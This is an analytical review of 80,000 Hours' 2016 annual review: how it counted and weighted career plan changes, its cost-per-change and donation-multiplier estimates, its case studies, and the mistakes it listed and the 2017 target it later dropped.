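# 80,000 Hours' 2016 annual review: its count of career changes, its cost-effectiveness estimates and its listed mistakes

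## What the 2016 review reported and how plan changes were counted

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that researches which careers do the most good and advises people on how to enter them. Its name refers to the rough number of hours in a working life. It is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with money and careers. Its founders began the project in 2011, while deciding what to do with their own careers, and developed its advice alongside academics at the University of Oxford. At the end of 2016, it had about four full-time staff and costs of around £250,000 a year, according to its annual review that December (80,000 Hours, 2016). It ran itself day to day but was legally part of the same entity as the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the wider movement. 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017*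 (2017) describes this arrangement as fiscal sponsorship. 80,000 Hours (2025) has since announced that it left Effective Ventures, by then its parent organisation, and now operates independently.

80,000 Hours does good indirectly, through people who choose different jobs or give more money away after using its career guide, workshops or one-to-one advice. Its counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens and what would have happened without it. In *Has 80,000 Hours justified its costs?*, 80,000 Hours (2016) described its founding idea as a multiplier: a little staff time might enable thousands of people to achieve far more than the staff could alone. The charity cared more about finding people for important jobs that were hard to fill than about raising donations, though it counted both. Most of the benefit would arrive years or decades after the advice, so the charity counted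 "significant plan changes" as an earlier measure.

The review consisted of several documents. The main post covers the year's work and the plans for 2017, *End of year update on plan changes* (2016) gives the detailed counts, and *Has 80,000 Hours justified its costs?* compares spending with estimates of value. On 24 December, 80,000 Hours also made its case to donors in *Why donate to 80,000 Hours*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement. The charity wanted to raise at least £1.7 million, four times as much as in its previous round, and the number of plan changes was central to its argument.

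### What counted as a plan change

The original definition of a plan change appears in 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness*, an evaluation of 107 cases that staff had collected by December 2013. A person had to report a shift of at least 20 percentage points in their confidence that they would pursue a given mission, cause or next step. They also had to credit 80,000 Hours with the shift, and there had to be a plausible account of how the charity had caused it. The smallest qualifying change would be something like a student reading an article on the site and moving from a 55% chance of medical school and 45% of law school to 75% and 25%.

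Few people think in such percentages, and in practice staff counted anyone whose preferred option had changed. 80,000 Hours' *New definition of a significant plan change*, from 2015, changed the definition to match this practice. A significant plan change now meant that someone told 80,000 Hours that the organisation had led them to change their intended career path, and believed the new path would do more good over their lifetime. The old definition was hard to measure and, taken literally, also included people who went from 80% to 100% sure of a plan they already had, whom staff never counted.

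Under the new definition, a person had to answer "yes" when a survey asked whether 80,000 Hours had caused them "to significantly change your career plans". They also had to name their old and new paths, say what kind of contact with the charity had caused the switch, and expect more impact from it, rather than just more job satisfaction. The definition included someone who had meant to be an academic and now wanted to enter politics, someone who moved from mathematics to economics within academia, and someone who had no plan before and had now settled on one. It excluded people who only grew more confident in an existing plan, and people who changed their minds about which world problem matters most but kept the same job and donations.

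80,000 Hours loosened these rules twice within months. In September 2015 it decided to count a change of degree course. On 30 October it halved the threshold for donors, so that a person who kept the same career now counted if they gave an extra 10% of their income instead of 20%. The Giving What We Can pledge is a public promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities, so from then on taking the pledge could be enough by itself to count as a plan change.

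80,000 Hours' *We've caused 188 significant plan changes* (2015) describes how staff screened one annual survey, which drew about 218 responses with the help of a $200 prize draw. Eighty-five people said that the charity had significantly changed their plans. Staff removed 13 whom they had already recorded the year before and another 18, a quarter of the new claims, mostly because they had not described a specific shift. That left 54. This kind of screening removes vague answers, but it cannot detect when someone describes a real change of career and is wrong about what caused it.

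### The ratings

80,000 Hours started rating each career change in October 2015. It explained that when a simple count is the target, the easiest way to raise it is to collect many small changes. Every week staff checked new reports against the definition, often contacted the person for more detail, and gave each change a score of 0.1, 1 or 10. The scores add up to the number of "impact-adjusted significant plan changes", or IASPC. Staff also scored cases from earlier years, so the published series goes back to 2013.

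The score stands for the extra counterfactual impact that staff expected from the change. 80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes*, from July 2016, describes a typical case of each:

- **10:** someone who, in large part because of 80,000 Hours, went to work at a highly effective organisation such as the charity evaluator GiveWell, began giving more than $100,000 a year to effective organisations, or became a major advocate of effective causes.
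- **1:** someone who took the Giving What We Can pledge, or who chose to "earn to give" (take a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income) in a medium-income career. People who set out to build skills for work on the most pressing problems also received a 1.
- **0.1:** someone who moved to a job or course that would build their skills and credentials, but with less sign of a focus on those problems, or who switched to an option that was not clearly better than the old one.

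Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-maker that later funded the charity, explained that 80,000 Hours had designed one IASPC to be worth about as much, in expectation, as one pledge. A change rated 10 should then be worth ten pledges, or a hundred of the smallest changes. In its appeal to donors, 80,000 Hours mentioned the objection that a 10 might deserve a 50, and replied that it found the ratio of ten to one reasonable.

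The ratings also changed what the charity's count measured. In 2015, 80,000 Hours had wanted a monthly count that was "relatively unambiguous", and planned to evaluate separately, every year or two, how much good the changes did that would not have happened anyway. Weekly scores for expected counterfactual impact made that harder question part of the count. The weighted total no longer simply records what users reported, but it is a better guide to value than an unweighted count if the scores are sound.

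### The 2016 figures

80,000 Hours published the following series in December 2016. The last row covers eleven months only.

| Year | Unique visitors to the site | New newsletter subscribers | New IASPC | Growth in IASPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 91,999 | 1,943 | 125.0 | n/a |
| 2014 | 149,164 | 2,283 | 148.7 | 19% |
| 2015 | 513,697 | 23,271 | 320.2 | 115% |
| 2016 (Jan–Nov) | 834,310 | 56,173 | 910.9 | 184% |

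The all-time total stood at 1,504.8, about three-fifths of which came from those eleven months. The unweighted count rose fourfold, from 353 people in 2015 (according to the July 2016 figures) to 1,414 in 2016, while the weighted total rose a little under threefold. The average score per person therefore fell from about 0.93 to 0.64. Small changes were growing fastest, as the charity had feared when it introduced the ratings.

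The review opens with a different comparison, between the plan changes recorded in October 2016 and an earlier target. In 80,000 Hours' *Summary of our annual review May 2015* (2015), the charity set a target of going from about ten significant plan changes a month to fifty by October 2016. It recorded more than 200 that month. Both the target and the result are unweighted counts. The target was set before the ratings existed, and the charity had in mind changes like those it had already seen, since 80,000 Hours' *Plans for the coming year May 2015* (2015) projected that 600 a year would bring the equivalent of 14 new effective altruist nonprofits annually. Many of the 200 must have been changes that staff scored at 0.1, and some may have qualified only under the looser rules of autumn 2015. October was also an unusually busy month, in the middle of a campaign at universities. Between September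 and November, the team gave over 20 workshops to more than 1,000 people and asked all of them afterwards whether their plans had changed.

80,000 Hours would have passed fifty a month on a stricter count too. A year later it published the number of changes at each rating for the twelve months from December 2015 to November 2016, which is enough to work out the sum in full.

| Rating | Changes | Share of changes | Contribution to IASPC | Share of IASPC |
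|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 793 | 54% | 79.3 | 9% |
| 1 | 653 | 45% | 653 | 71% |
| 10 | 19 | 1% | 190 | 21% |
| Total | 1,465 | 100% | 922.3 | 100% |

Leaving out every change rated 0.1, the remaining 672 come to 56 a month on average over the whole year.

The weights mostly work as the charity intended at the bottom of the scale, where more than half of the people account for less than a tenth of the total. At the top, 19 people account for a fifth. Changes rated 1 make up about 70% of the total, and 80,000 Hours also attributed most of the year's growth to them. The number of changes rated 10 grew much more slowly. Staff expected about a tenth of the 1s to become 10s over the following years, since such a large shift seldom happens at once.

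Because so much of the total came from one category, it depended heavily on whether staff scored people at 0.1 or 1. If they had scored 100 of the 653 people at 0.1 instead of 1, the year's total would have dropped by 90, or about 10%. Moving five people from 10 to 1 would have lowered it by 45.

### What the changes consisted of

80,000 Hours sorted the 32 career changes it had rated 10 in 2015 and 2016 by the path each person had entered. Half of the people (16) had gone to work at effective altruist organisations. Five were earning to give and expected to donate more than $100,000 a year, three were wealthy donors to the charity's preferred causes, and three ran effective altruism student groups. Two had gone into AI safety research. The other three were a person building up the AI safety field, a graduate student in machine learning and the founder of a company serving the global poor.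 The changes the charity valued most were therefore largely moves into its own movement, so how much a reader values them will depend on their opinion of that movement's organisations.

Staff drew random samples of 30 from the 2016 cases at the lower ratings. In the sample of changes rated 1, seven people had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, five were heading for policy work on the charity's top problems, and three were entering the corporate sector to gain skills they meant to use on those problems. The rest were spread across start-ups, data science, doctoral study and other paths, with one or two people in each. Thirty cases give only a rough picture of a group of about 650. Pledge-takers make up 23% of the sample, but their share of the whole group could plausibly be anywhere between 10% and 42%. The charity separately tracked 115 people who took the pledge in 2016 because of 80,000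 Hours, equal to 13% of the year's IASPC.

The sample of 0.1s contains many of the same career moves as the 1s. Ten of the 30 people were going into the corporate sector for skills, three were going into policy, two were changing to a quantitative degree and one was entering data science. They differed from the 1s in the note beside each category, "less evidence planning to work on top problem areas". Notes to that effect cover 20 of the 30 cases. A tenfold difference in score between people making the same move therefore often depended on how convincingly they had expressed their motives in a survey or an email.

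In October 2016 the charity added questions to its surveys, and about 450 of the year's 1,414 people had answered them by the time of the review. Of the changes, weighted by rating, 55% included looking for a job that builds better "career capital" (skills, connections and credentials that help later), 41% included more involvement in the effective altruism community and 28% included work on a different global problem. 68% of respondents said that they liked the ideas of effective altruism but were not yet active. The respondents were people who saw the new questions and chose to answer them, so unlike the groups of 30, they are not a random sample.

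80,000 Hours described one figure from these answers differently in two documents. In the metrics update, it wrote that 15% "of people who said" they now intended to work on a different problem had chosen only its top priority areas, such as AI risk and biosecurity. In the appeal to donors, it applied the 15% to everyone who had changed plans, which gave more than 200 people in 2016. If the metrics update is correct, the 15% applies only to the respondents who had switched problems, about a quarter of the total, and the number is nearer 60. The published tables do not show which description is correct.

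### How the reports arrived

Users rarely report a career change without being asked, so the count depends heavily on how often and where the charity asks. By 80,000 Hours' breakdown, 30% of the IASPC in 2016 came from its online tools, which ask users whether the charity has changed their plans. Feedback forms from workshops and coaching accounted for 29%, staff writing to users individually for 13%, the annual survey of newsletter readers for 10%, and a standing survey on the website for 7%. Another 10% came from Giving What We Can members who had first heard of the pledge through 80,000 Hours. The charity wrote to them and asked how likely they would have been to take the pledge otherwise.

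Surveying users more often produces more reports of plan changes, even if the advice has the same effect. 80,000 Hours surveyed users more often in 2016, and acknowledged in the review that some of its growth came from "tracking a greater fraction of plan changes rather than causing more of them". It did not estimate how much. Visitors to the site rose 1.6-fold between 2015 and 2016, while IASPC per thousand visitors rose from 0.62 to 1.09, or about 1.75-fold. Multiplied together, these roughly give the overall 2.8-fold rise. Part of the increase in IASPC per visitor came from the main workshop, which the team created only in December 2015 and went on to give to over 2,000 people. The rewritten career guide may also have contributed. More frequent surveying would raise the figure too, and the published numbers are not enough to separate its effect from the others.

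The count also missed some plan changes. Some people who changed plans never filled in a survey, and 80,000 Hours noted that others may have been influenced indirectly without knowing the source. The definition also excluded small shifts. Under-reporting at a constant rate would make every year's total too low without affecting the growth rate, but in 2016 the reporting rate changed during the period being compared.

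Timing also distorts the counts, because the charity counts a change in the month when it learns of it, which can be long after the advice that prompted it. It started outreach in 2011 but collected no plan changes until 2013, so the 2013 figure reflects three years of work. The delay is especially long for changes rated 10. 80,000 Hours later estimated an average of two years between a person's first contact with the site and the report of such a change. Many of the 10s in the 2016 total therefore result from a smaller team's work in 2014, and much of the effect of the 2016 programmes would appear only in later counts.

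If someone whom staff had recorded in 2015 reported a bigger change in 2016, they moved that person to the 2016 count. Together with some cases that new information had disproved, this lowered the 2015 total from 326.9 in the July update to 320.2 in December. The practice makes growth look slightly faster, 184% instead of 179%, because it takes weight from the earlier year and adds it to the later one. The unweighted figures for the first years changed much more. The original evaluation had found 107 cases by the end of 2013, but the July 2016 update lists 26 for 2013 and 74 for 2014. 80,000 Hours explained its revisions in the same way but called them slight, which hardly describes a drop of that size.

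The counts depend on people's own accounts of why they changed their minds. In its first evaluation, 80,000 Hours judged that such accounts were more likely to overstate its influence than understate it, because the respondents were supporters and about a quarter of them knew the staff personally. It hoped then to hand more of the evaluation to outsiders and perhaps run a randomised trial of its coaching, but the 2016 totals still came from users' reports and the staff's own scores.

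Most of these accounts also describe what people intend to do. The definition requires a change in the path that a person intends to pursue, and staff sorted the sample of 1s by what people "now intend to do". The evidence of results is stronger for changes rated 10. A year later, 80,000 Hours judged that 72% of the people behind the 2016 changes rated 10 were already having an impact, for instance in a nonprofit job, and that 18% had yet to pass any major milestone in their new direction. It gave no such breakdown for the changes rated 1, which make up most of the total.

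## Estimates of what a plan change cost and was worth

80,000 Hours also used its weighted count to calculate how much money and time its results had taken. By November 2016 it had spent about £700,000 and about 28 person-years of work, including the time of interns, freelancers and volunteers, and had recorded about 1,500 IASPC. It calculated that each IASPC had taken £470 and roughly one week of one person's time. To judge whether that was worthwhile, it also had to estimate what the time could have achieved elsewhere and how much good an IASPC did.

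### Costs

Staff had estimated in an earlier review that they would each have given away about £18,000 a year if they had earned to give instead. Over 28 years of staff work, this opportunity cost comes to £504,000, which brings the total to £1.2 million. The charity treated the £18,000 as a lower bound and used a round £1.5 million, or £1,000 per IASPC. It left out gifts in kind, the largest being $40,000 a month of free advertising from Google. At face value, the advertising was worth more than the charity's cash budget for 2016, but the charity would never have paid that much for it.

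The financial cost per IASPC had fallen every year, according to figures that 80,000 Hours described as preliminary:

| Year | Financial cost | Cost per IASPC |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | £116,019 | £928 |
| 2014 | £121,003 | £814 |
| 2015 | £221,380 | £691 |
| 2016 (Jan–Nov) | £228,080 | £250 |

Part of the drop in 2016 may only reflect that year's more frequent surveys. Including opportunity costs, 80,000 Hours put the 2016 figure at "perhaps £500". A year later, using revised accounts and a higher value for staff time, it calculated total costs for 2016 of $758,674, or about $820 (roughly £650) per IASPC.

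A donor thinking of giving more needs to know what additional plan changes would cost, which can differ from the average. 80,000 Hours thought £250 was also a reasonable estimate of this cost, though probably too high. Staff guessed that if they had done no work in 2016, they would still have recorded about 30 IASPC a month from earlier years' work. If they stopped work at the end of 2016, they expected about 50 a month to keep arriving for at least six months. They therefore reasoned that 2016's work would lead to more changes after the year ended than earlier work had led to during it.

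This comparison is too generous, because some of the later 50 a month would also come from work done before 2016. Thirty a month over eleven months is 330 IASPC that the year's spending did not buy, and excluding them raises the cost to £393 each. The work of 2016 would make up the 330 in less than seven months if it accounted for all of the 50 a month, but would take more than sixteen months if it accounted for only the extra 20.

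The charity also cited its workshops, which had produced plan changes for about £210 each. When a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked about marginal costs, 80,000 Hours replied that it could fill several times as many workshops as it was running. But it had decided to work on the online guide in 2017 instead of expanding the workshops, so their cost is weak evidence of what new donations would buy. Its published plans for 2017 are more informative. It aimed for 2,000 IASPC on an expanded budget of £929,571, or £465 each before opportunity costs. The charity expected a rise of this kind. It thought that it was underspending, that it might be worth paying five times £250, and that some of the 2017 spending would bring results only in later years.

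### The value of a pledge

The easiest benefit to put a number on was the money that people promised when they took the Giving What We Can pledge. The charity's calculation has three steps:

- The 115 people who took the pledge because of 80,000 Hours made up 13% of the IASPC in 2016.
- Each pledge was worth £58,000 in extra donations to top charities, so the average IASPC was worth 13% of £58,000, or about £7,500.
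- At £500 per IASPC, including opportunity costs, each pound spent produced £15 in donations.

At the historical cost of £1,000, the same calculation gives a multiplier of 7.5. It is cautious in one respect, because it attributes the cost of all the plan changes to the pledges and assigns no value to anything else. On that basis, 80,000 Hours spent about £3,800 per pledge.

The £58,000 is the sterling equivalent of $73,000, an estimate by the organisation that runs the pledge. Giving What We Can calculated the value of its members' promises in a public spreadsheet, which starts from everything that people who joined between 2009 and 2014 had pledged to give over their working lives:

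| Step | Assumption | Remaining value |
|---|---|---|
| Total pledged | | $344.3m |
| Remove members who leave or stop giving | 4.8% a year | $122.2m |
| Discount future gifts | 3.5% a year | $69.4m |
| Adjust for members giving more than they pledged | × 1.17 | $81.2m |
| Keep only gifts they would not have made anyway | 51% | $41.4m |
| Count gifts outside the top charities at half value | 46% goes to top charities | $30.2m |
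| Add credit for improving the choice of charity for other gifts | | $43.4m |

The last step accounts for 30% of the final value. The "additional donations" in the 80,000 Hours calculation therefore seem to include some money that members would have given anyway, but to charities that Giving What We Can considered less effective.

This version of the spreadsheet comes to $54,096 per member instead of $73,000, which may explain a discrepancy in the 2016 review. At £58,000 each, 115 pledges would be worth £6.7 million, but the review's summary gives a total of about £5 million. At the exchange rate the charity used, $54,096 is £43,000, which would make 115 pledges worth £4.9 million. Neither document explains the difference. With a total of £5 million, the multiplier is 11 instead of 15.

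80,000 Hours left people out of the 115 if they said they would have joined soon anyway. It acknowledged that some of the others might have joined a couple of years later, but thought they roughly balanced the people it had helped to persuade whom Giving What We Can counted as its own. Its website statistics showed that five to ten people a month, or 60 to 120 a year, took the pledge after clicking through from its pages. These figures support the number of people who came by this route, but not the claim that they would never have pledged otherwise.

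The charity also doubted whether it should use Giving What We Can's deduction for gifts that members would have made anyway, because members had been asked what they would have given if Giving What We Can hadn't existed, not if 80,000 Hours hadn't. It expected its own pledgers to be better than average, because they were more likely to log their donations and would probably earn more. Giving What We Can also counted the full value of such pledges in its own multiplier of 104, so adding the two charities' results together counts the same gifts twice.

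An average can also mislead when the group is this small. Giving What We Can's *2020–2022 impact evaluation* (2023) found that less than 1% of its donors had given half of the money it recorded. That is about one person in a group of 115, so the 2016 pledges could be worth far more or far less than £6.7 million depending on whether they include such a donor.

Later estimates of the average are much lower. In December 2017, 80,000 Hours cited a figure of $60,000 per pledge, said it might be a little high for new members, and also tried $20,000. The 2020–2022 evaluation gives $22,000, excluding the ten largest donors. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* gives $15,000 and reports that members drop out faster than the organisation had thought. It also recommends that a partner organisation credit itself with $10,000 for bringing in a new pledge. With the rest of the 2016 calculation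 unchanged, $22,000 gives a multiplier of about 4.5, $15,000 gives 3 and $10,000 gives 2. These figures describe a later and larger membership, so they do not show what the people who joined in 2016 later gave. They still make the 2016 multiplier of 15 look very optimistic, though a multiplier of 2 or 3 would cover the costs.

### The survey of large donors

80,000 Hours made a separate estimate for people who were earning to give. It asked 20 of the largest donors among those who had changed their plans how much they had given since, how much they expected to give over the next three years, and whether they had made a lifetime pledge. It also asked how much of this money they would not have given to equally effective charities without 80,000 Hours. Fifteen of the 20 replied.

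| | Total | Share credited to 80,000 Hours | Amount credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given, 2010–2016 | £2.3m | 29% | £0.7m |
| Expected, 2017–2019 | £12.7m | 48% | £6.1m |
| Lifetime pledges | £50.6m | 37% | £18.7m |

The charity had spent £1.5 million in total, about two pounds for every extra pound donated so far, which is a multiplier of about 0.5. Adding the gifts expected by 2019 raises the multiplier to 4.5. The charity then estimated the lifetime incomes of those who had made a lifetime pledge (two-thirds of the group) and multiplied these by the percentages pledged, which gave a multiplier of 12.7.

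Donors had not yet given 90% of the money behind the 4.5 figure. They expected to give almost thirteen times as much per year in 2017–2019 as they had averaged since 2010. 80,000 Hours attributed this to their youth and quickly rising incomes, which is plausible, but such donors can also change jobs or see a company fail. The charity did ask them to allow for the chance that they would stop earning to give. Only about 14% of the expected £6.1 million had to arrive to cover the £1.5 million. The survey is therefore much better evidence that the charity would recover its costs than that it would recover them four or twelve times over.

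The donors also credited 80,000 Hours with a larger share of their future gifts than of their past ones. If the share stayed at 29%, the multiplier up to 2019 would be 2.9. 80,000 Hours called these percentages the hardest part of the estimate, since most of the donors had several influences. It hoped that errors would average out, but recognised that people might flatter the charity by overstating its influence, or might be unwilling to admit that influence or even unaware of it.

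Some of the donors might otherwise have done valuable work directly, for instance in academia. The charity guessed that accounting for this would remove at most half of the value. Subtracting the full half as well leaves 1.5. The charity also had not discounted future gifts. It estimated that a 5% discount rate over 15 years would halve their value, which matters most for the lifetime figure.

Other omissions make the estimate too low. It includes nothing for the five donors who did not reply, or for people whom 80,000 Hours had influenced without recording a plan change. The charity also left out three people who each expected to give more than $100 million over their lives, because they had not yet made significant donations. Even a small improvement in how any of them spent that money would be worth more than all the other gifts in the survey up to 2019.

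### Organisations that plan changers helped to build

Over 80% of the plan changes did not involve extra donations, and 80,000 Hours believed that most of its value came from these changes. In its appeal to donors, it estimated that moving someone into one of its top problem areas cost £3,300. It reached this figure by dividing £500 by 15%, its disputable figure for such switches. On the narrower reading in its metrics update, the cost is closer to £12,000.

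The charity used case studies to estimate the benefits. It expected the best 5% of changes to account for perhaps half of the total impact. It also thought many of the cases could each justify everything it had ever spent, so a reader who doubted most of them could still conclude that the spending was worthwhile.

The argument is valid in that a few large successes can make up for many failures, but the ten doubtful cases are not ten independent chances of being right. Staff chose them because they had turned out well, and judged most of them the same way, by asking the people involved and then estimating what would have happened otherwise. If that method tends to give the charity too much credit, it does so in all of those cases. Staff also deducted nothing for people who might have made worse choices because of the charity's advice.

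The largest claim concerns the Global Priorities Project (GPP), a group in Oxford that compared the world's problems and advised governments on which to tackle first. GPP had argued for spending more of Britain's aid on research, and in late 2015 the government moved £2.5 billion towards it. The think tank Policy Exchange (2016) describes this sum as development research spending in the government's new aid strategy. The sum matches the total of two funds in a table by the Center for Global Development, the £1 billion Ross Fund and the £1.5 billion Global Challenges Research Fund. Sebastian Farquhar, who had helped advise policy-makers on the subject, estimated that the shift would do as much for health as giving $1.5 billion to $30 billion to charities like the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. 80,000 Hours quoted the range as £1.4 billion to £24 billion.

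80,000 Hours' share of the credit for this depends first on its role in GPP. GPP's first employee had left pure mathematics partly because of 80,000 Hours and probably would not have had the job without it, although the community around the charity had mattered more than its guide or coaching. The charity also helped GPP raise £50,000 and write its first business plans. Two researchers it had influenced joined GPP in 2016, after the government's decision, though one had helped prepare the estimates in the proposal. 80,000 Hours concluded that GPP would probably not have existed without it, but that the Centre for Effective Altruism would have done some policy work anyway.

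The next step in the argument is weaker, because 80,000 Hours said in the annual review that it did not know how far GPP had been necessary for the decision. At the low estimate of £1.4 billion, 80,000 Hours would cover its costs if it had raised the chance of the decision by about 0.1 percentage points, but not if it had raised it by only 0.01. No interview or document could distinguish between the two. The case therefore shows how large the charity's impact might have been, but gives almost no evidence of its actual size.

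The value of the research itself is also uncertain. The UK government's *GCRF value for money assessment* (2025) rated 89% of a sample of awards from the larger fund as adequate, good or excellent, but it judged them against the fund's own standards, not by whether the money did more for health than the aid it replaced.

For three other organisations, the charity assumed a small effect and multiplied it by the money involved:

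| Organisation | What it does | Assumed effect of 80,000 Hours | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Pledge | Asks entrepreneurs to pledge part of their profits | An extra 1% of $170m goes to highly effective charities | £1.4m |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | Recommends animal charities | Began at least a year sooner | £1.6m |
| Raising for Effective Giving | Raises money from poker players | Progressed six months faster | £216,000 |

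The evidence is best for Animal Charity Evaluators, which grew out of an intern's project at 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours housed the project at first, built its website and introduced it to its first donors, but staff thought that someone else would eventually have set up a similar group. The 1% for Founders Pledge was openly a guess. These successes may also be hard to repeat with new donations. In its 2017 review, 80,000 Hours wrote that some of its most valuable past changes had come from research and networking that it might not be able to do again.

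### Potential AI safety researchers

In 2015, 80,000 Hours decided that technical research on AI safety needed more people. It used its career review of the field and its workshops to find about 60 people who had relevant expertise and seemed serious about the problem, and it gave one-to-one advice to the 50 or so most promising. Forty-six had reported a plan change. Most were still far from doing research. There were 21 software engineers, 14 people applying to graduate school, 13 master's students and 12 undergraduates, with some people in more than one group. Only three were working on a relevant doctorate.

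People in the field had told the charity that they would give up $1 million a year in donations for one new safety researcher. The charity argued that a single success would therefore justify its costs. The $1 million is about £800,000, so one researcher would be worth the £1.5 million after roughly two years, if the valuation was right and the person would not otherwise have entered the field. The valuation came from unnamed people answering a hypothetical question, and a reader who thinks AI safety is less important would put it much lower.

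By December 2016 one member of the group had taken a job at a top AI organisation and said they would not have applied without the charity's encouragement. 80,000 Hours did not say whether the job was in safety. A year later it reported that more than 15 people were at graduate school aiming for technical safety research because of its advice. One had published a paper on the subject and three more were writing one. Some may have come from outside the original 50, but the numbers show that the charity was moving people towards the field, not only collecting statements of interest. This evidence is more direct than in the GPP case because each person's route can be followed, but the result still depends on the value placed on a researcher.

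### The comparison with GiveWell's charities

The estimates overlap and cannot simply be added up, because many of the large donors had also taken the Giving What We Can pledge. A third had not, and others meant to give more than they had pledged, so 80,000 Hours calculated that 40–50% of the large donors' donations were additional to the pledge estimate. A second calculation, based on the share of all pledged money that comes from the top tenth of donors, gave 25%. Between about £1.7 million and £3.4 million of the £6.7 million credited to the charity up to 2019 was therefore not already counted in the pledge estimate.

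80,000 Hours said it was 90% confident that donations to it had so far done more good than donations to the charities GiveWell recommends. It based this confidence on the large number of examples, though it considered each one debatable, and it did not calculate the 90% figure.

The comparison also depends on where the money went. In 2016, 54% of the pledge donations went to GiveWell-recommended charities, and the large donors expected to send them 20% of their gifts. Most of the rest was for work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and for "meta-charities", which raise money or recruit people for other causes. A donor who cares only about global poverty would therefore count a much smaller sum. If 20% of all the large donors' gifts up to 2019 went to GiveWell-recommended charities, those charities would receive about £1.3 million of the £6.7 million,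 slightly less than the £1.5 million 80,000 Hours had cost. To justify that cost, such a donor would have to rely on the pledges, where even a multiplier of 3 falls to about 1.6 without the other causes.

For donors who shared the charity's view of which problems matter most, past gifts and pledges made it reasonable to think it had covered its costs, and the careers it had changed might bring much larger gains. In its appeal, 80,000 Hours suggested that people unwilling to act on weak evidence might do better to support GiveWell's recommendations. It also thought the multiplier was not the main reason to donate, because most of the value lay in the chance that the charity would grow to ten or a hundred times its size. It compared asking whether it had justified its costs to asking whether Google was profitable in 2000.

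## The listed mistakes and how the growth figures changed later

Since 80,000 Hours rested its case mainly on its growth, it matters how well the growth figures for 2016 have held up. The first warning about them is in the annual review itself, in a section called "Challenges and mistakes". 80,000 Hours opened that section by writing that progress had been ahead of expectations and that it did not feel it had made any major mistakes. It then listed ways in which the year could have gone better:

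| Problem | Stated cause | Stated remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The charity found no long-term freelance web engineer, despite a recruitment round and a trial | None, though staff concluded that a part-time engineer needs several days with the existing one and experience of remote work | Try again in 2017 for a full-time engineer, at a higher salary |
| The new head of growth took longer than expected to settle in | Remote work, and a fifth of working time spent on other projects | Longer training at the start, a first month in the same place as the team, fewer part-time staff |
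| The book version of the career guide came out over a month late and may have reached fewer people | The slow start of the head of growth, extra work on marketing workshops, too many projects at once | None beyond those for the other problems |
| Staff wrote fewer career reviews and profiles of global problems than planned | One researcher spent longer on the systems for tracking plan changes and another on outreach, and priorities kept changing | None beyond those for the other problems |
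| Too many competing priorities | Frequent switches between projects, made worse by working in different offices | More focused plans, and one office in the San Francisco Bay Area for all full-time staff |
| About 70 emails went unanswered for six months | A fault in a new email program | None, though better testing could have found the fault earlier |
| High-value plan changes grew by about 50% and medium-value ones by 360% | High-value changes take several years, so they reflected the work of a smaller team in 2014 | A special focus on high-value changes at the start of 2017 |

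Apart from the last, these are problems of running a small office. Competing priorities contributed to several of the others. In October, for example, staff were signing up students on campuses, giving workshops and promoting the book all at once. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, a page that collects the errors from its successive reviews, also lists a lack of focus for 2012, 2014 and 2015.

The remedies had mixed results. The whole team had moved to the Bay Area by April 2017 but moved back to Britain in 2019, and 80,000 Hours wrote that leaving in 2016 may have been a mistake. The head of growth left during 2017, but a former web engineer returned almost full-time.

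None of the mistakes 80,000 Hours listed concerned whether the plan changes were real, whether it had caused them or whether staff had rated them correctly. It also listed no errors in its advice, although it had done so in 2015. That year it worried that it had led some people to turn down jobs at high-impact organisations by overemphasising the idea that someone else would do the job equally well.

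A year later, 80,000 Hours found a problem with the advice it gave in 2016. The career guide encouraged readers to build career capital early on, and some of the most engaged readers concluded that they should enter consulting, software engineering or technology start-ups. 80,000 Hours thought these were rarely the best first steps for people who wanted to work on its top problems. It called this a misunderstanding, but accepted that it had overemphasised flexible skills and had ranked consulting and tech entrepreneurship at the top of its list of careers. In its samples of 2016 plan changes, 13 of the 60 people were heading for the corporate sector to gain skills. So some of the year's total may have come from moves the charity would soon have advised against.

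### The 2017 target

The charity wrote that the slow growth of high-value changes "wasn't a mistake but could be a worrying trend". Its later counts show much the same gap in growth. Changes rated 10 rose from 11 in 2015 to 19 in 2016, while those rated 1 rose from 144 to 653.

For 2017 the charity chose to focus on "upgrading", or increasing the proportion of high-value changes. About 10,000 people had read most of the career guide, and staff guessed it would be easier to involve them more deeply than to find new readers. But the same plan set a target of tripling the monthly IASPC, from 150 to 450, and reaching 2,000 over the year. The charity called this target "achievable but aggressive" and estimated that meeting it would take about twice the rate of plan changes per user and 50% more users.

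The two aims conflicted because of how the points worked. Even if staff had been sure of recording 50 changes rated 10 in 2017, more than twice as many as in 2016, those would have added only 500 points, and changes rated 0.1 about 73 more. The remaining 1,430 or so points would have had to come from changes rated 1, and there had been 653 of those in 2016. To reach 2,000 points, the charity would realistically have had to find far more people making medium-sized changes, which meant doing more of the introductory work it had decided to put second.

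Staff soon acted on the other aim. In the 2016 review they had described workshops as more effective than one-to-one advice, because a workshop for 30 people led to about three plan changes right away, while individual advice took about 24 hours to achieve the same result. In February 2017 they stopped giving workshops and put two full-time staff on individual advice. They had found that an invitation at the end of a specialist article attracted very promising people, with the article on AI risk alone bringing in one or two a month. Advising these people produced more IASPC per hour than workshops did, and many more changes rated 10.

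In June the charity dropped the IASPC target and aimed instead for 40 changes rated 10 over the year. It had recorded 50 by the end of November. The total on the original weights was 1,205, 31% more than in 2016 but far short of 2,000.

The 50 changes rated 10 that were recorded in 2017 also fit 80,000 Hours' 2016 expectation that about a tenth of the changes rated 1 would later be rated 10. Of the 50, 69%, or about 35, had previously been rated 1. That is 4% of the 866 changes rated 1 recorded by the end of 2016, although some of the 35 people may have first reported a change in 2017. The delay between the two ratings was therefore probably part of the reason for the slow growth in 2016. The new advice service and extra efforts to find and assess cases also raised the 2017 figure.

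The review of December 2017 lists the abandoned target as a mistake, for three reasons:

- IASPC did not properly capture the value of changes rated 10.
- The projects planned for the year were better suited to producing changes rated 1.
- A change rated 10 takes one to three years to produce, so work begun in January would mostly pay off after the year had ended.

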